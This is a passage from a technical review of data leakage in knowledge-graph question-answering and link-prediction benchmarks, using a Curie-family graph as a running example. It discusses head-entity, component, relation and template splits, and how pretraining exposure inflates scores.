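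Leakage also changed which systems looked best. In the experiments of Akrami and colleagues, ComplEx placed the correct entity among its top ten 83.2% of the time on FB15k, compared with 62.4% for the older TransE. On FB15k-237, ComplEx scored 42.3% and TransE 47.5%. Much of the apparent progress since TransE had come from learning which relations were inverses. That skill has little practical value here because Freebase added each fact together with its reverse, so nobody would need to predict one from the other.

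Removing relations also changes the difficulty of the remaining task, so the drop in scores from FB15k to FB15k-237 doesn't measure leakage alone. Comparing test cases within FB15k avoids this problem. Dettmers and colleagues' ConvE system ranked the correct entity first for 64.3% of test cases with a redundant counterpart and 37.3% of those without one. Other differences between the relations may explain part of this 27-point gap.

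Some graphs store the same fact under two relation names. YAGO3-10, another link-prediction benchmark, has the relations "is affiliated to" and "plays for", which mostly connect the same athletes to the same clubs. Akrami and colleagues found that 2,561 of its 5,000 test triples had such a duplicate in the training set. Templates would turn each pair into two differently worded questions with the same head entity and answer.

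Longer paths can also reveal a test fact. On the Curie graph, (Irène Joliot-Curie, mother, Marie Curie) and (Marie Curie, spouse, Pierre Curie) together suggest that Pierre was Irène's father. *LineaRE* (2020), which introduces another link-prediction system, reports that 22.37% of FB15k's test triples can be inferred from a path of two or three training triples. This figure doesn't measure how often systems use such paths.

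### Other questions about the same person

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) introduced ScientistQA, a set of 2,925 questions that provides the best direct measurement of what siblings contribute. Each question gives a short description that broadly fits two similar scientists, then a fact that rules one out, and the model has to choose between them. For example, a description might fit both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi until it adds that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. The questions are more elaborate than those made from single-triple templates, but several of them concern the same person.

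Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, trained classifiers to detect when a language model had answered one of these questions wrongly. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. AUROC does not measure how many questions the language model answered correctly.

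Tong and colleagues compared two classifiers. A perturbation detector blanks out parts of the question, records how the language model's preference between the two scientists changes, then deletes the most influential part and repeats the process. It combines the recorded changes with some of the model's hidden states. A hidden-state probe is a small neural network that uses only a hidden state from the middle of the language model. Both classifiers were tested with a split that kept all questions about a person together and with an ordinary random split. In the table, "known facts" means questions for which a separate test had shown that the language model knew the relevant facts.

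| Language model and questions | Perturbation detector, grouped by person | Perturbation detector, random | Hidden-state probe, grouped by person | Hidden-state probe, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, known facts | 0.908 | 0.917 | 0.765 | 0.904 |
| Llama, all | 0.794 | 0.819 | 0.626 | 0.808 |
| Mistral, known facts | 0.824 | 0.846 | 0.681 | 0.867 |
| Mistral, all | 0.739 | 0.789 | 0.585 | 0.788 |
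| Qwen, known facts | 0.861 | 0.887 | 0.713 | 0.863 |
| Qwen, all | 0.720 | 0.768 | 0.565 | 0.783 |

The random split changes the perturbation detector's score by less than one point on Llama's known facts (0.908 against 0.917) and by at most five points anywhere. The hidden-state probe gains between 14 and 22 points. On Llama's known facts, the probe scores well below the perturbation detector when questions are grouped by person, but the two look almost equally good when questions are split at random.

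In this test, Llama's known-facts set has 1,077 questions in 335 person groups, or about 3.2 per group. If the groups were equal in size and a random 80% of the questions went into training, about 97% of test questions would have a sibling (another question from the same group) in the training set.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The grouped scores come from five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set, while the random scores come from separate held-out sets. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that this difference could account for part of the rise. They also report some results inconsistently. In the text, they give the probe's grouped score on Llama's known facts as 0.730 instead of 0.765, and they write that they did not complete the comparison for Mistral and Qwen, although their table has results for both. Still, the perturbation detector's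 scores rose far less after a similar change of procedure, so the procedure alone probably doesn't explain the probe's rise.

A likely explanation is that the hidden state carries information about the person in the question, so the probe can learn which scientists the language model tends to get wrong. In a further test that fits this explanation, Tong and colleagues trained detectors on Llama's known-facts questions and applied them unchanged to 849 questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. The perturbation detector scored 0.931, while a hidden-state probe of the same type scored 0.677. They caution that overlap between people may not be the only reason for the gap.

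## How does a head-entity split work, and what does it guarantee?

A head-entity split puts all template questions about one head entity into the same set (training, validation or test), much as grouping by person did for ScientistQA.

### The procedure

The question generator already knows which entity each question starts from, so the split takes little extra work:

1. Label each question with the graph identifier of its head entity. For a multi-hop question, this is the entity at the start of the path.
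2. Merge identifiers that refer to the same entity.
3. Group the questions by identifier.
4. Shuffle the groups and add whole groups to the test set until it has about the intended number of questions. Fill the validation set in the same way and leave the rest for training.
5. Compare how often each relation and each number of hops occurs in the three sets. If the proportions differ too much, shuffle again.
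6. Check that no identifier occurs in more than one set.

Grouping questions by name instead of identifier would fail when templates use alternative names for the same entity. Questions about "Marie Curie" and "Maria Skłodowska-Curie" would form two groups, and one could go into the training set and the other into the test set.

Splitting by identifier can fail too, because some graphs store the same entity under two identifiers. *VitaGraph* (2025), which describes a cleaned-up biomedical graph, counts it as leakage when a link held out for testing appears in the training data under the entity's duplicate. To find duplicates, a builder can adapt a lookup from *Dr. Free* (2026), a paper on search agents. The lookup maps every name and alias in Wikidata5M to an identifier, after removing notes such as "(city)", standardizing how accented letters are encoded and converting to lower case. Two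 identifiers with the same name may be duplicates or, like the two Londons, different places, so someone has to check each match.

Any processing step that learns from the data should come after the split. Tong and colleagues rescaled and compressed the inputs to their perturbation detector, fitting both steps on the training questions alone. They also balanced their groups so that each fold had a similar proportion of correct and wrong answers.

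### The guarantee

If h(q) is the head entity of question q, the split ensures that

{h(q) : q in training} ∩ {h(q) : q in test} = ∅

Under a head-entity split, no test question has the same head entity as a training question. A reworded copy of a question comes from the same triple and has the same head entity, so both versions go into the same set. Siblings have the same head entity by definition, so they also stay together, however many questions each entity has.

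A head-entity split guarantees only that no test question has the same head entity as a training question. That entity can still occur in training as an answer or a bridge entity.

The ten forward questions from the Curie graph form six groups. One possible shuffle gives this 80/20 split:

| Head entity | Relations asked about (gold answers) | Set |
|---|---|---|
| Irène Joliot-Curie | place of birth (Paris), mother (Marie Curie), spouse (Frédéric Joliot-Curie) | Training |
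| Pierre Curie | place of birth (Paris), spouse (Marie Curie) | Training |
| Frédéric Joliot-Curie | place of birth (Paris) | Training |
| Warsaw | country (Poland) | Training |
| Paris | country (France) | Training |
| Marie Curie | place of birth (Warsaw), spouse (Pierre Curie) | Test |

If the builder adds the reworded question "Where was Marie Curie born?", it goes into Marie's group in the test set. The three-hop question that leads from Irène to Poland goes into Irène's group in the training set, even though its path passes through Marie.

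Whole groups are harder to balance than single questions. A test set of exactly two questions must consist of Marie's group, Pierre's group, or any two of the three groups with one question, which gives five options. If the shuffle picks Warsaw and Paris, the training set has no "country" questions, and the test measures how a system handles a new relation as well as new entities. The relation "mother" has only one question, so no split can put it in both sets. Rare relations cause the same difficulty in large benchmarks.

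### How much KEEN's split prevented

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, used a split of this kind for a probe called KEEN. The probe predicts what share of questions about an entity a language model will answer correctly. Its only input comes from the model's hidden states for the entity's name, in the prompt "This document describes" followed by the name. To train and test it, Gottesman and Geva took 3,472 entities from PopQA, an existing benchmark, and generated questions from Wikidata triples with handwritten templates for 42 relations. They then divided the entities at random:

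| Set | Entities | Share of entities | Questions | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2,223 | 64.0% | 12,324 | 64.4% |
| Validation | 555 | 16.0% | 3,003 | 15.7% |
| Test | 694 | 20.0% | 3,821 | 20.0% |

With thousands of groups, random assignment brought the shares of questions within half a percentage point of the shares of entities.

These counts give an average of 5.5 questions per entity. By the sibling formula, if every entity had that many, a question-level split with the same proportions would have left about 99% of test questions with a sibling in training. About 70% of the entities, or roughly 2,400, would have had questions in both sets. The real figures would be somewhat lower because some entities have more questions than others.

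Such an overlap would have been especially damaging for KEEN because the probe's input depends only on the entity's name. The probe would have received the same input in training and testing, and could have memorised a score for each entity. Because the entities were kept apart, memorised scores cannot explain the correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 between its predictions and the accuracy of six language models. Predictions based on Wikipedia page views reached only 0.25 to 0.32.

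The split also limits the effect of a possible error in the templates. In the published list, the templates for place of birth and place of death both have the wording for where the person was born. If the questions were generated with this wording, some people have two identical questions with different gold answers. The head-entity split keeps each pair in one set, whereas under a question-level split a system could be trained on one answer and tested on the other.

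### Questions that name two entities

The question "Were Marie Curie and Pierre Curie born in the same city?" belongs to two groups, one for each person. To keep each entity on one side of the split, the builder can draw a new graph that links any two entities named in the same question. A connected component of this graph is a set of entities that are linked to each other, directly or through others, and to nothing outside the set. The builder assigns each component, with all its questions, to either training or test. No question names entities from two components, so no named entity can appear in both training and test questions.

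Predicting which drugs act on which proteins raises the same problem, because each record names both a drug and a protein. *How to approach machine learning-based prediction of drug/compound–target interactions* describes a way to split such pairs by connected component that also keeps similar drugs together and similar proteins together.

A few questions can join much of the data into one component. Suppose the Curie benchmark also has a question comparing Marie with Pierre and another comparing Irène with Frédéric. The four people then form two components, and the builder can still use one couple for training and the other for testing. A third question, comparing Irène with Marie, joins all four into one component. If that component goes into training, only the questions about Warsaw and Paris remain for the test set.

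This often happens with real data. In *A landscape for drug-target interactions based on network analysis*, Galan-Vasquez and Perez-Rueda (2021) found 165 components in a network of approved drugs and their targets, but one component held 90% of the network. A builder can't split such a network 80/20 without breaking up that component.

Combining two grouping rules can have the same effect. Zheng and Xu (2026), in *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora*, examined six collections of instructions and similar texts. They grouped short passages by near-identical wording, by source document, and by both rules together. A stock sentence that occurs in two documents then joins everything in both. The table gives the share of passages in the largest component:

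| Collection | Same wording | Same document | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doc2Dial | 1.3% | 1.6% | 98.8% |
| MyFixit | 0.2% | 0.1% | 41.6% |
| Human Know-How | 0.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| OpenPI | 1.9% | 0.1% | 10.6% |
| X-WLP | 0.5% | 0.9% | 10.4% |
| WIQA | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.5% |

Grouping template questions by gold answer as well as head entity could cause the same collapse. On the Curie graph, the answer "Paris" alone would put Irène, Pierre and Frédéric in one component. The WIQA results show that a collapse isn't inevitable, so it makes sense to measure the components before choosing a split. The most useful figure is the largest component's share of the questions, since a component with more than 20% of them cannot fit into a 20% test set.

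### Splitting a giant component

The builder can first assign each entity to the training or test set, then discard every question that names one entity from each. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) uses this method for pairs of related words. *FactNet* (2026) similarly keeps a test item that draws on several groups of facts only if all those groups are in the same set.

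This can discard a large share of the data. If a proportion p of entities goes to the training side and the two entities in each question are assigned independently, the training set keeps p² of the questions and the test set keeps (1 − p)². With p = 0.8, these are 64% and 4%, and the remaining 32% are discarded. To make the test set 20% of the questions kept, the builder has to put a third of the entities on the test side, which discards 44% of the questions.

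*Refnd* (Lavertu, Côté and colleagues, 2026) describes a less wasteful way to split biochemical data. The method divides a giant component into communities, which have many links inside them and few between them, and assigns each whole community to training or testing. It then deletes any training item still linked to a test item. If questions are linked whenever they name the same entity, this method gives the same guarantee as a split by component. It deletes fewer questions than randomly assigning entities would, but each community may cover a narrow subject, such as one sport, so the test set can become less varied.

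Finding the best split of this kind is difficult. *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL* proves that a general version of the problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. The DataSAIL software therefore looks for a good split but does not guarantee the best one.

**Removing the most connected entities.** Removing a few entities that hold a component together may also split it. *Building a Dataset for Music Sample Identification* (2026) does this with a graph of music samples. Removing nodes with several parents created 198 new components with about 10,000 nodes. According to the paper, some of these components are not truly separate and may leak information between the sets.

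*Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) lets training and test questions share medical concepts and single triples so that the benchmark covers more of medicine. Most test questions share at least one triple with the training set, and 1.0% repeat a complete chain of three. The paper reports accuracy by the number of shared triples, but the overall score doesn't measure how well the system handles new entities.

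### CronQuestions

CronQuestions, which Saxena and colleagues built after criticising the overlap in MetaQA, has a stricter rule than a plain head-entity split. The benchmark contains questions about time, such as "When did Obama hold the position of President of USA". Its graph has 125,000 entities and 328,000 facts from Wikidata, with start and end years.

Saxena and colleagues began with 30 templates for five common relations: membership of a sports team, position held, award received, spouse and employer. The templates cover five kinds of reasoning, from looking up one date to finding who held a position before someone else. Annotators reworded the templates, which gave 246. A paraphrasing program then produced more, and after annotators checked them, the total was 654. Saxena and colleagues filled these with entity names and aliases to create 410,000 questions, 350,000 for training and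 30,000 each for validation and testing.

The split must meet two conditions. The test set must not contain paraphrases of training questions, and training and test questions must not share any entities, except events such as the Second World War. The second condition almost makes the first unnecessary, because a paraphrase names the same entities as the original.

The second condition covers every entity that a question mentions, except events. In "When did Obama hold the position of President of USA", it applies to both Obama and the office. Saxena and colleagues explain that if a training question mentions Obama, no test question may mention him. The rule as they state it does not cover answers, so if Obama is the answer to a training question, a test question may still ask which award he received in a particular year.

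They admit that the rule may look like "an overabundance of caution", but they wanted systems to reason about time instead of guessing from entities seen in training. The rule blocks guesses learned from other questions that name the same entity, but it can't ensure that a question requires reasoning about time. The survey *Temporal Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (2024) describes a later version of the benchmark that removes "pseudo-temporal" questions.

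Saxena and colleagues don't explain how they applied the rule to questions with two named entities. A question about when Messi played for FC Barcelona links the player to the club, the club to its other players, and those players to their other clubs. Keeping all linked entities in the same set would probably put much of the sports data there, so they may have had to discard questions that crossed the split. They also don't say why they exempted events, but a likely reason is that events would have made this problem worse. They kept only events with at least 50 associated facts, and a single war can appear in questions about many different offices.

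### When a head-entity split does not fit

Many systems that predict missing facts learn a separate vector for each entity. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Query Entity-Oriented Graph Neural Networks for Knowledge Graph Completion* that such a system can handle only entities it saw in training. If the builder withholds every fact about Marie Curie from training, the system has no useful vector for her, and the test cannot measure how well it predicts her missing facts.

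A builder can still split the questions by entity if the system may learn from the whole graph. CronKGQA, which Saxena and colleagues designed for CronQuestions, learns its vectors from the graph's facts, including facts about entities in test questions. It correctly answered 98.7% of questions that need a single fact, but only 39.2% of those that need several. The single-fact result shows that the system learned to match new questions to facts it already had, but it doesn't show that the system could work out facts about unfamiliar entities.

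A system needs another way to describe entities that are absent from the training graph. He and colleagues use an entity's type, such as person or film, and the facts around it. *RADAR* (Xue, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the entities' names to a language model. However, its method for predicting missing facts first gets a list of candidates from an older system with one vector per entity, and that step would have to be replaced for the method to work on new entities.

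A head-entity split of the facts is also the wrong way to test whether a model has absorbed what it was taught. The main test set of Dhankhar and colleagues cannot be used to measure how many training facts a model retained, because it shares no triple with the training set. A better test would teach the model written statements about all the entities and split only the questions by head entity, so that the model is given example questions about some entities and then tested on the rest.

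In a similar experiment, Gottesman and Geva chose 20 entities from KEEN's test set and trained the language model LLaMA2 7B on Wikipedia passages about each one in turn. On average, its accuracy on questions about the chosen entity rose by 16 percentage points, and KEEN's prediction rose by 18. The KEEN probe had been trained only on other entities, so its split remained valid even though the language model had been trained on text about the test entities.

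*IRC-Bench* (2026), which asks systems to recognise an entity from someone's memories of it, defines leakage differently for trained and prompted models. It puts all passages about the same entity in one set and confirms that no entity appears in more than one set. For models trained on the benchmark, this ensures that the correct answer to a test question was never an answer in training. For prompted models, the paper does not count prior knowledge of the entity as leakage, because the benchmark is meant to test that knowledge.

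## What can still leak when no head entity is shared?

Under a head-entity split, a test entity can still occur in training as an answer or a bridge entity. This is common in a connected graph. In the Curie graph, five of the six head entities (all except Irène) are also the tail of another entity's triple. If the builder holds out any one of these five, that entity still appears in training as an answer.

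### What the two sets still have in common

In the table below, the test set consists of the questions about Marie Curie, as in the example split of the Curie graph, except in the third row, where it consists of the questions about Frédéric.

| What both sets contain | Training question (gold answer) | Test question (gold answer) | What the training question gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test head, as an answer in training | Who is the spouse of Pierre Curie? (Marie Curie) | Who is the spouse of Marie Curie? (Pierre Curie) | The answer |
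| The test head, as a bridge entity in training | What is the country of the place of birth of the mother of Irène Joliot-Curie? (Poland) | What is the place of birth of Marie Curie? (Warsaw) | The country in which the answer lies |
| The answer | What is the place of birth of Pierre Curie? (Paris) | What is the place of birth of Frédéric Joliot-Curie? (Paris) | A likely answer |
| The relation and its template | What is the place of birth of Pierre Curie? (Paris) | What is the place of birth of Marie Curie? (Warsaw) | What the wording means and what kind of answer it needs |
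| The whole relation path | What is the country of the place of birth of Pierre Curie? (France) | What is the country of the place of birth of Marie Curie? (Poland) | Which links to follow, and in what order |

Builders usually intend the overlap in relations, because a system needs some examples of what "place of birth" means. The overlap in bridge entities can reveal test facts if the training data includes the full path behind each question. The training question about Irène's mother would then come with the triple (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw), which is the test fact.

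Reverse questions can also leak. "Who was born in Warsaw?" names Warsaw, so a builder who groups questions by the entity they name can put it in training while Marie's own questions are in the test set. Grouping by the head of the original triple keeps that pair together, but it can let a training question name a test entity. For example, "Who is the child of Marie Curie?" comes from one of Irène's triples, so it would go into training even though Marie is in the test set.

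One remedy is to delete every training question whose path contains a test head in any position. With Marie in the test set, this removes the questions about Irène's mother and Pierre's spouse, leaving six of the eight one-hop training questions. The question about Irène's mother was the only example of the relation "mother".

### Choosing what to keep apart

A builder can divide a benchmark by something other than the head entity. Each choice supports a different claim about a system that scores well:

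| Split by | What it keeps out of training | What can still overlap | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | The identical question | Reworded and reverse questions, other facts about the entity | The system can answer more questions of the same kind, possibly about the same facts |
| Triple | Every question made from the test triple | Other facts about the entity, the same fact stored as another triple | It can answer about a new fact, perhaps by inference from related ones |
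| Head entity | Other questions that name the test entity | The entity as an answer or bridge, common answers, relations, templates | It can answer questions about entities that no training question named |
| All entities | The test entities and answers in any position | Relations, templates, relation paths | It can apply familiar relations to unfamiliar entities |
| Relation | All questions that use the relation | Entities, the same facts under an inverse or similar relation | It can handle a relation without training examples |
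| Template | The test wording | The facts, entities and relations behind it | It can understand a new way of asking |
| Relation path | The test sequence of relations | Each relation by itself, single facts along the path | It can combine familiar relations in a new way |
| Domain | Questions from a whole subject area | General relations, templates, common answers such as countries | It can carry what it learned over to a new subject |

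Separating all entities in a connected graph requires discarding some triples. The ten Curie triples form such a graph. The builder could put Marie, Warsaw and Poland on the test side and all other entities on the training side. That leaves two test triples and five training triples, and discards the three that link Marie to her husband and daughter.

A relation split can also leak facts. If a graph stores both "mother" and "child", a random division of relations can put (Irène Joliot-Curie, mother, Marie Curie) in training and (Marie Curie, child, Irène Joliot-Curie) in the test set. The builder therefore has to keep inverse and near-identical relations on the same side of the split.

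### Withholding relations

Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues (2022), in *QAMPARI*, used a relation split for questions that each have at least five answers, such as "Who was drafted by the Brooklyn Nets?". They wanted the training set to teach systems to return long lists of answers, without letting them memorise how particular Wikidata relations appear in text. They divided 135 relations at random into two halves and assigned questions by three rules:

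- A question with one relation goes to the same side as its relation.
- A question that chains two relations goes to the test side if either is a test relation.
- A question that combines two conditions, such as films that one person produced and another directed, goes to the test side only if both relations are test relations.

The rule for combined conditions can let test relations into training. If "producer" is a training relation and "director" a test relation, the rule, taken literally, puts a question with both into training, where a system can learn how people ask about directors. The effect is probably small, since only 2,301 of the 61,911 training questions combine conditions. Under the rule for chains, a test question may contain one familiar relation, so a correct answer doesn't show that the system could handle two new ones.

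The three rules also don't depend on entities, so a training question can ask which films Clint Eastwood directed while a test question asks which he produced, and the two answer lists overlap.

### Keeping equivalent facts together

A split by triple fails when a graph stores the same fact more than once. To avoid this, *FactNet* first groups Wikidata statements that express the same fact, such as a length given in two different units. It then hashes each group's identifier, which produces a number that looks random but is always the same for the same identifier. Groups whose number ends in 00 to 79 go to training, those ending in 80 to 89 go to validation, and those ending in 90 to 99 go to the test set. The assignment doesn't depend on the order of the data and is the same for all of the benchmark's tasks.

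Discarding questions that span two sets removes many questions and leaves few for testing. If the two facts in a two-hop question are assigned to sets independently, the question has a 34% chance of being discarded and only a 1% chance of ending up in the test set.

Grouping missed some repetitions. Two groups can contain the same head, relation and tail but differ in details such as dates, for example when someone holds the same office twice. A further check for these cases removed about 2% of the validation and test triples.

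The text that accompanies the facts can also leak answers. Some link prediction systems read a description of each entity, and a description of Marie Curie may well mention Warsaw, her birthplace. *FactNet* therefore hides text about the relation being tested. Without this masking, the mean reciprocal rank of one system, KG-S2S, rose from 0.298 to 0.351, and part of the higher score came from finding answers in the descriptions. (Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, so 1 is perfect.)

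Most test entities also appear in the training data. The link prediction task has 4.18 million training triples for 248,000 entities, or about 17 per entity. A good score therefore shows that a system can predict missing facts about entities it was trained on.

### New combinations of relations

The i.i.d., compositional and zero-shot levels come from the benchmark GrailQA, and Jiang and Usbeck turned them into a procedure. Let S(q) be the set of relations, classes and operations in the database query for question q, and let S(train) be the set of all such items that occur in training.

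1. If a training question has exactly the same set S(q), the level is i.i.d.
2. If no training question has that set but S(q) ⊆ S(train), the level is compositional.
3. If S(q) contains an item outside S(train), the level is zero-shot.

Suppose the training set has one-hop questions about places of birth, countries and spouses. "What is the country of Paris?" is i.i.d., "What is the country of the place of birth of Marie Curie?" is compositional, and "Who is the mother of Irène Joliot-Curie?" is zero-shot.

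The procedure sorts the items before comparing them, so it ignores their order. "The mother of the spouse of Irène" and "the spouse of the mother of Irène" count as the same combination, although the first is Frédéric's mother and the second is Pierre Curie. An i.i.d. question can therefore have a relation path that never occurred in training.

Jiang and Usbeck also wrote a program that divides existing benchmarks again to get more questions at the harder levels. It selects zero-shot candidates first, then compositional ones, then i.i.d. ones. After each of the first two rounds, it returns questions that don't fit the intended level to the pool. The table gives the percentage of held-out questions at each level:

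| Benchmark | i.i.d. | Compositional | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| QALD-9, original | 30.7 | 35.3 | 34.0 |
| QALD-9, new split | 8.1 | 23.7 | 68.2 |
| LC-QuAD, original | 43.4 | 55.9 | 0.7 |
| LC-QuAD, new split | 21.0 | 64.6 | 14.4 |
| LC-QuAD 2.0, original | 76.5 | 15.7 | 7.8 |
| LC-QuAD 2.0, new split | 40.6 | 32.7 | 26.8 |

The original LC-QuAD test set had only seven zero-shot questions, so its overall score said almost nothing about new relations.

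TeBaQA matches each question to a query pattern and fills in the details. Its F1 score, which combines the share of returned answers that are correct with the share of correct answers returned, fell to 0.0 at every level on the new split of LC-QuAD. Jiang and Usbeck attribute this mainly to leakage in the original split, where the use of templates meant that the training set contained features of the test questions. Leakage can't easily explain a score of zero on the i.i.d. questions, because their combinations of relations occur in the new training set. A fault in training or running the system on the new split seems at least as likely. Jiang and Usbeck also report that scores can rise on the new LC-QuAD split, so a higher share of hard levels does not lower every system's result.

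### New entities and new operators

In *HOME-KGQA*, Egami, Ohta and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of split on questions about a simulated household. A typical question asks how many times the resident opened the fridge between two dates, and the system has to write a database query that returns the answer. In one setting, the test questions use relations and operators seen in training but include unseen entities or values. In the other, every test query contains at least one operator missing from training, such as COUNT, AVG or "<". Each setting has 350 training and 700 test questions.

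These are the percentages of exactly correct results on the original, unparaphrased questions:

| System | Unseen entities | Unseen operators |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, trained on the benchmark | 46.2 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the benchmark | 14.8 | 26.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, searching the graph with a few examples | 13.7 | 5.3 |

Both trained models did better on the split that was meant to be harder. The two test sets contain different questions, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of new operators alone. For the trained GPT-4o mini, accuracy on questions that ask for a count, average or similar figure fell from 17.1% to 8.8%, as expected, but accuracy on questions about places rose from 33.6% to 86.8%, which more than made up for the loss. The operators were also new only relative to the 350 training questions, since both models date from 2024 and their earlier training data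 almost certainly included many database queries with COUNT.

Egami and colleagues call their operator split "compositional", following the wording of Jiang and Usbeck's definition. But Jiang and Usbeck's procedure includes COUNT in S(q), so it would label a question "zero-shot" if its COUNT operator was unseen. Results with the same label can therefore come from different tests.

### Measuring overlap instead of removing it

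A benchmark can also allow some overlap and report scores by the amount of overlap in each question. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* does this for a medical model trained on 24,660 multiple-choice questions with paths of one to three hops. Its test set has 3,675 questions with two to five hops. The main text describes a strict separation of paths and entities between training and test, but the paper's overlap figures contradict this.

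For each test question, the researchers found the longest run of consecutive triples that also occurs in a single training question. The model answered 82.0% of questions correctly when they shared no triples with a training question and 78.4% when they shared three in a row. The researchers conclude that the model learned to combine facts rather than memorising paths.

The comparison is too weak to support that conclusion. Only about 37 test questions share a run of three triples, so 78.4% is roughly 29 correct answers. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 89%, so overlap could still give a sizeable advantage. The groups also differ in difficulty, since a question needs at least three hops to share three triples.

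Counting consecutive triples also understates how many facts a test question shares with training. If each triple in a four-hop question appears in a different training question, the longest shared run is one, even though training covered all four facts. A more informative breakdown would count all shared triples and compare only questions with the same number of hops.

### Facts the model has already read

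A language model may have been pretrained on the facts that a benchmark tests, and no split of the benchmark can prevent this pretraining exposure. A benchmark's builder can withhold every triple about Marie Curie from the training set, but the model's developers have probably trained it on her Wikipedia article. The pretraining data can also include the benchmark's own questions and answers if they are online.

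Such exposure is a problem only when researchers want to attribute a correct answer to something other than memory, such as graph search, a hypernetwork or a chain of reasoning.

Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, tested how well six recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could answer 125 Wikidata questions without a graph. The questions came from LC-QuAD 2.0 and the tenth edition of QALD. Scores are F1, computed from the words an answer shares with the gold answer. With no facts supplied, the models averaged 0.299. When they were given triples from the graph, their score rose from 0.231 to 0.710 on the LC-QuAD questions but fell from 0.427 to 0.270 on the QALD questions.

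The supplied triples contained the answer for only 16 of the 43 QALD questions, compared with 76 of 82 for LC-QuAD, so the QALD result doesn't mean that graphs are useless for harder questions. Scores also depend on the prompt. When Canedo told the models to use only the provided facts and then provided none, their score dropped from 0.299 to 0.035. A test without the graph therefore reveals exposure only if the prompt lets the model use what it already knows.

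Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, looked at exposure by comparing models with different training cutoffs, the dates at which their training text ends. All of them answered the same questions, written in March 2024, with no documents to consult. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Model | Training cutoff | Films, all | Films, fast-changing facts | Sports, all | Sports, fast-changing facts |
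|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2023 | 24.4 | 5.4 | 16.2 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | October 2023 | 34.3 | 15.6 | 23.8 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | mid-2024 | 43.9 | 22.3 | 32.7 | 27.4 |

When asked for Denis Villeneuve's latest film, the two older models named *Dune* from 2021, and Qwen3 correctly named *Dune: Part Two*.

Qwen3 is rated 84 points higher than Qwen2 on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. This is a clear improvement, as it implies that people would prefer Qwen3's reply about 62% of the time. Lin and colleagues argue that better general ability cannot explain the gains because the ratings rose by only 6.7%, but that percentage means little, since the zero point of such ratings is arbitrary. The steep rise on fast-changing facts is better evidence of exposure, though newer models may also remember more of what they read.

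A model that has been exposed to a fact does not necessarily know it either. On questions about facts from *FactNet*'s test set, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 22.4% incorrectly in English and 44.1% in low-resource languages. A score on public facts therefore mixes what the model remembers with what it works out, in proportions that vary with the language and the subject.

### Recent, private and invented facts

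**Facts from after the training cutoff.** To reduce the chance that models had seen the facts in training, Lin and colleagues built HybridRAG-Bench from recent scientific papers. Their program collects papers from a chosen period, has a language model extract a knowledge graph, samples paths from the graph and writes questions using both the path and the supporting text. It then automatically removes unclear or unanswerable questions. The three versions, on artificial intelligence, policy and bioinformatics, have 2,869 questions in total. Human reviewers judged 92% of the gold answers in a sample correct.

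Seven models prompted without any documents scored between about 20% and 44%, although Lin and colleagues assume that models cannot answer these questions from memory. Qwen2.5-72B, whose training text ends in October 2023, answered 18% to 21% of single-hop questions correctly. New papers repeat many older facts, so the answer to a question drawn from a recent source may not be recent.

Without documents, the same model correctly answered 56% to 69% of counterfactual questions, which change one detail of a path and ask what would follow, but only 7% to 16% of ordinary multi-hop questions. Many counterfactual questions seem to need general reasoning more than the contents of a particular paper. They make up only 12% of the benchmark but account for roughly 31% of the model's correct answers.

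This protection is also temporary, because later models may have been trained on the same papers. The program can generate new questions from newer papers, but scores on the old and new versions are hard to compare.

**Private or simulated graphs.** A company's internal graph avoids public exposure, but outsiders can't check the questions or repeat the test. Egami and colleagues instead simulated 100 days of activity in a household, so no model could have been trained on facts such as which day the resident opened the fridge before they published the data. They also published their programs, so others can generate a new household once models have been trained on the old one.

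A low score on such a graph does not prove there was no exposure. Without examples or training, GPT-4o mini scored zero on the household questions, but it also scored zero on three benchmarks made from public facts. It had to write a query for a database it had not seen, so even a model that knew the answer would have failed. The simulated home is simpler than real life, with only one resident, and general knowledge, such as the fact that most fridges are in kitchens, still helps with some questions.

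**Invented entities.** A builder can also invent people and places and link them with ordinary relations. No earlier text says where an invented scientist was born, so the system must get the answer from the supplied graph or from training on the new facts. Such a benchmark cannot measure what a model already knows. Invented facts can also follow patterns that a system can learn, for example if the program gives most of its scientists the same birthplace. If the builder only replaces the names in a real graph, a distinctive combination of facts may still identify the original entity. For example, a scientist with two Nobel Prizes in different sciences and a daughter who also won one may be recognizable as Marie Curie.

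## How much of a score comes from recognising the template?

A head-entity split keeps questions about a test entity out of training but leaves the same templates in both sets. A system that can search the graph may need only familiar templates to answer nearly every test question. If each template stands for one relation path, the system only has to recognise the template, copy the entity's name and follow the path.

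### Answering by template lookup

Suppose that Marie Curie's questions are in the test set and Pierre Curie's are in the training set. One training question is "What is the country of the place of birth of Pierre Curie?", with the gold answer France. A simple program could use it like this:

1. Replace Pierre's name with a blank, which leaves "What is the country of the place of birth of [X]?"
2. Search the graph for a two-hop path from Pierre to France. The only one is "place of birth" followed by "country".
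3. Store this path with the pattern.
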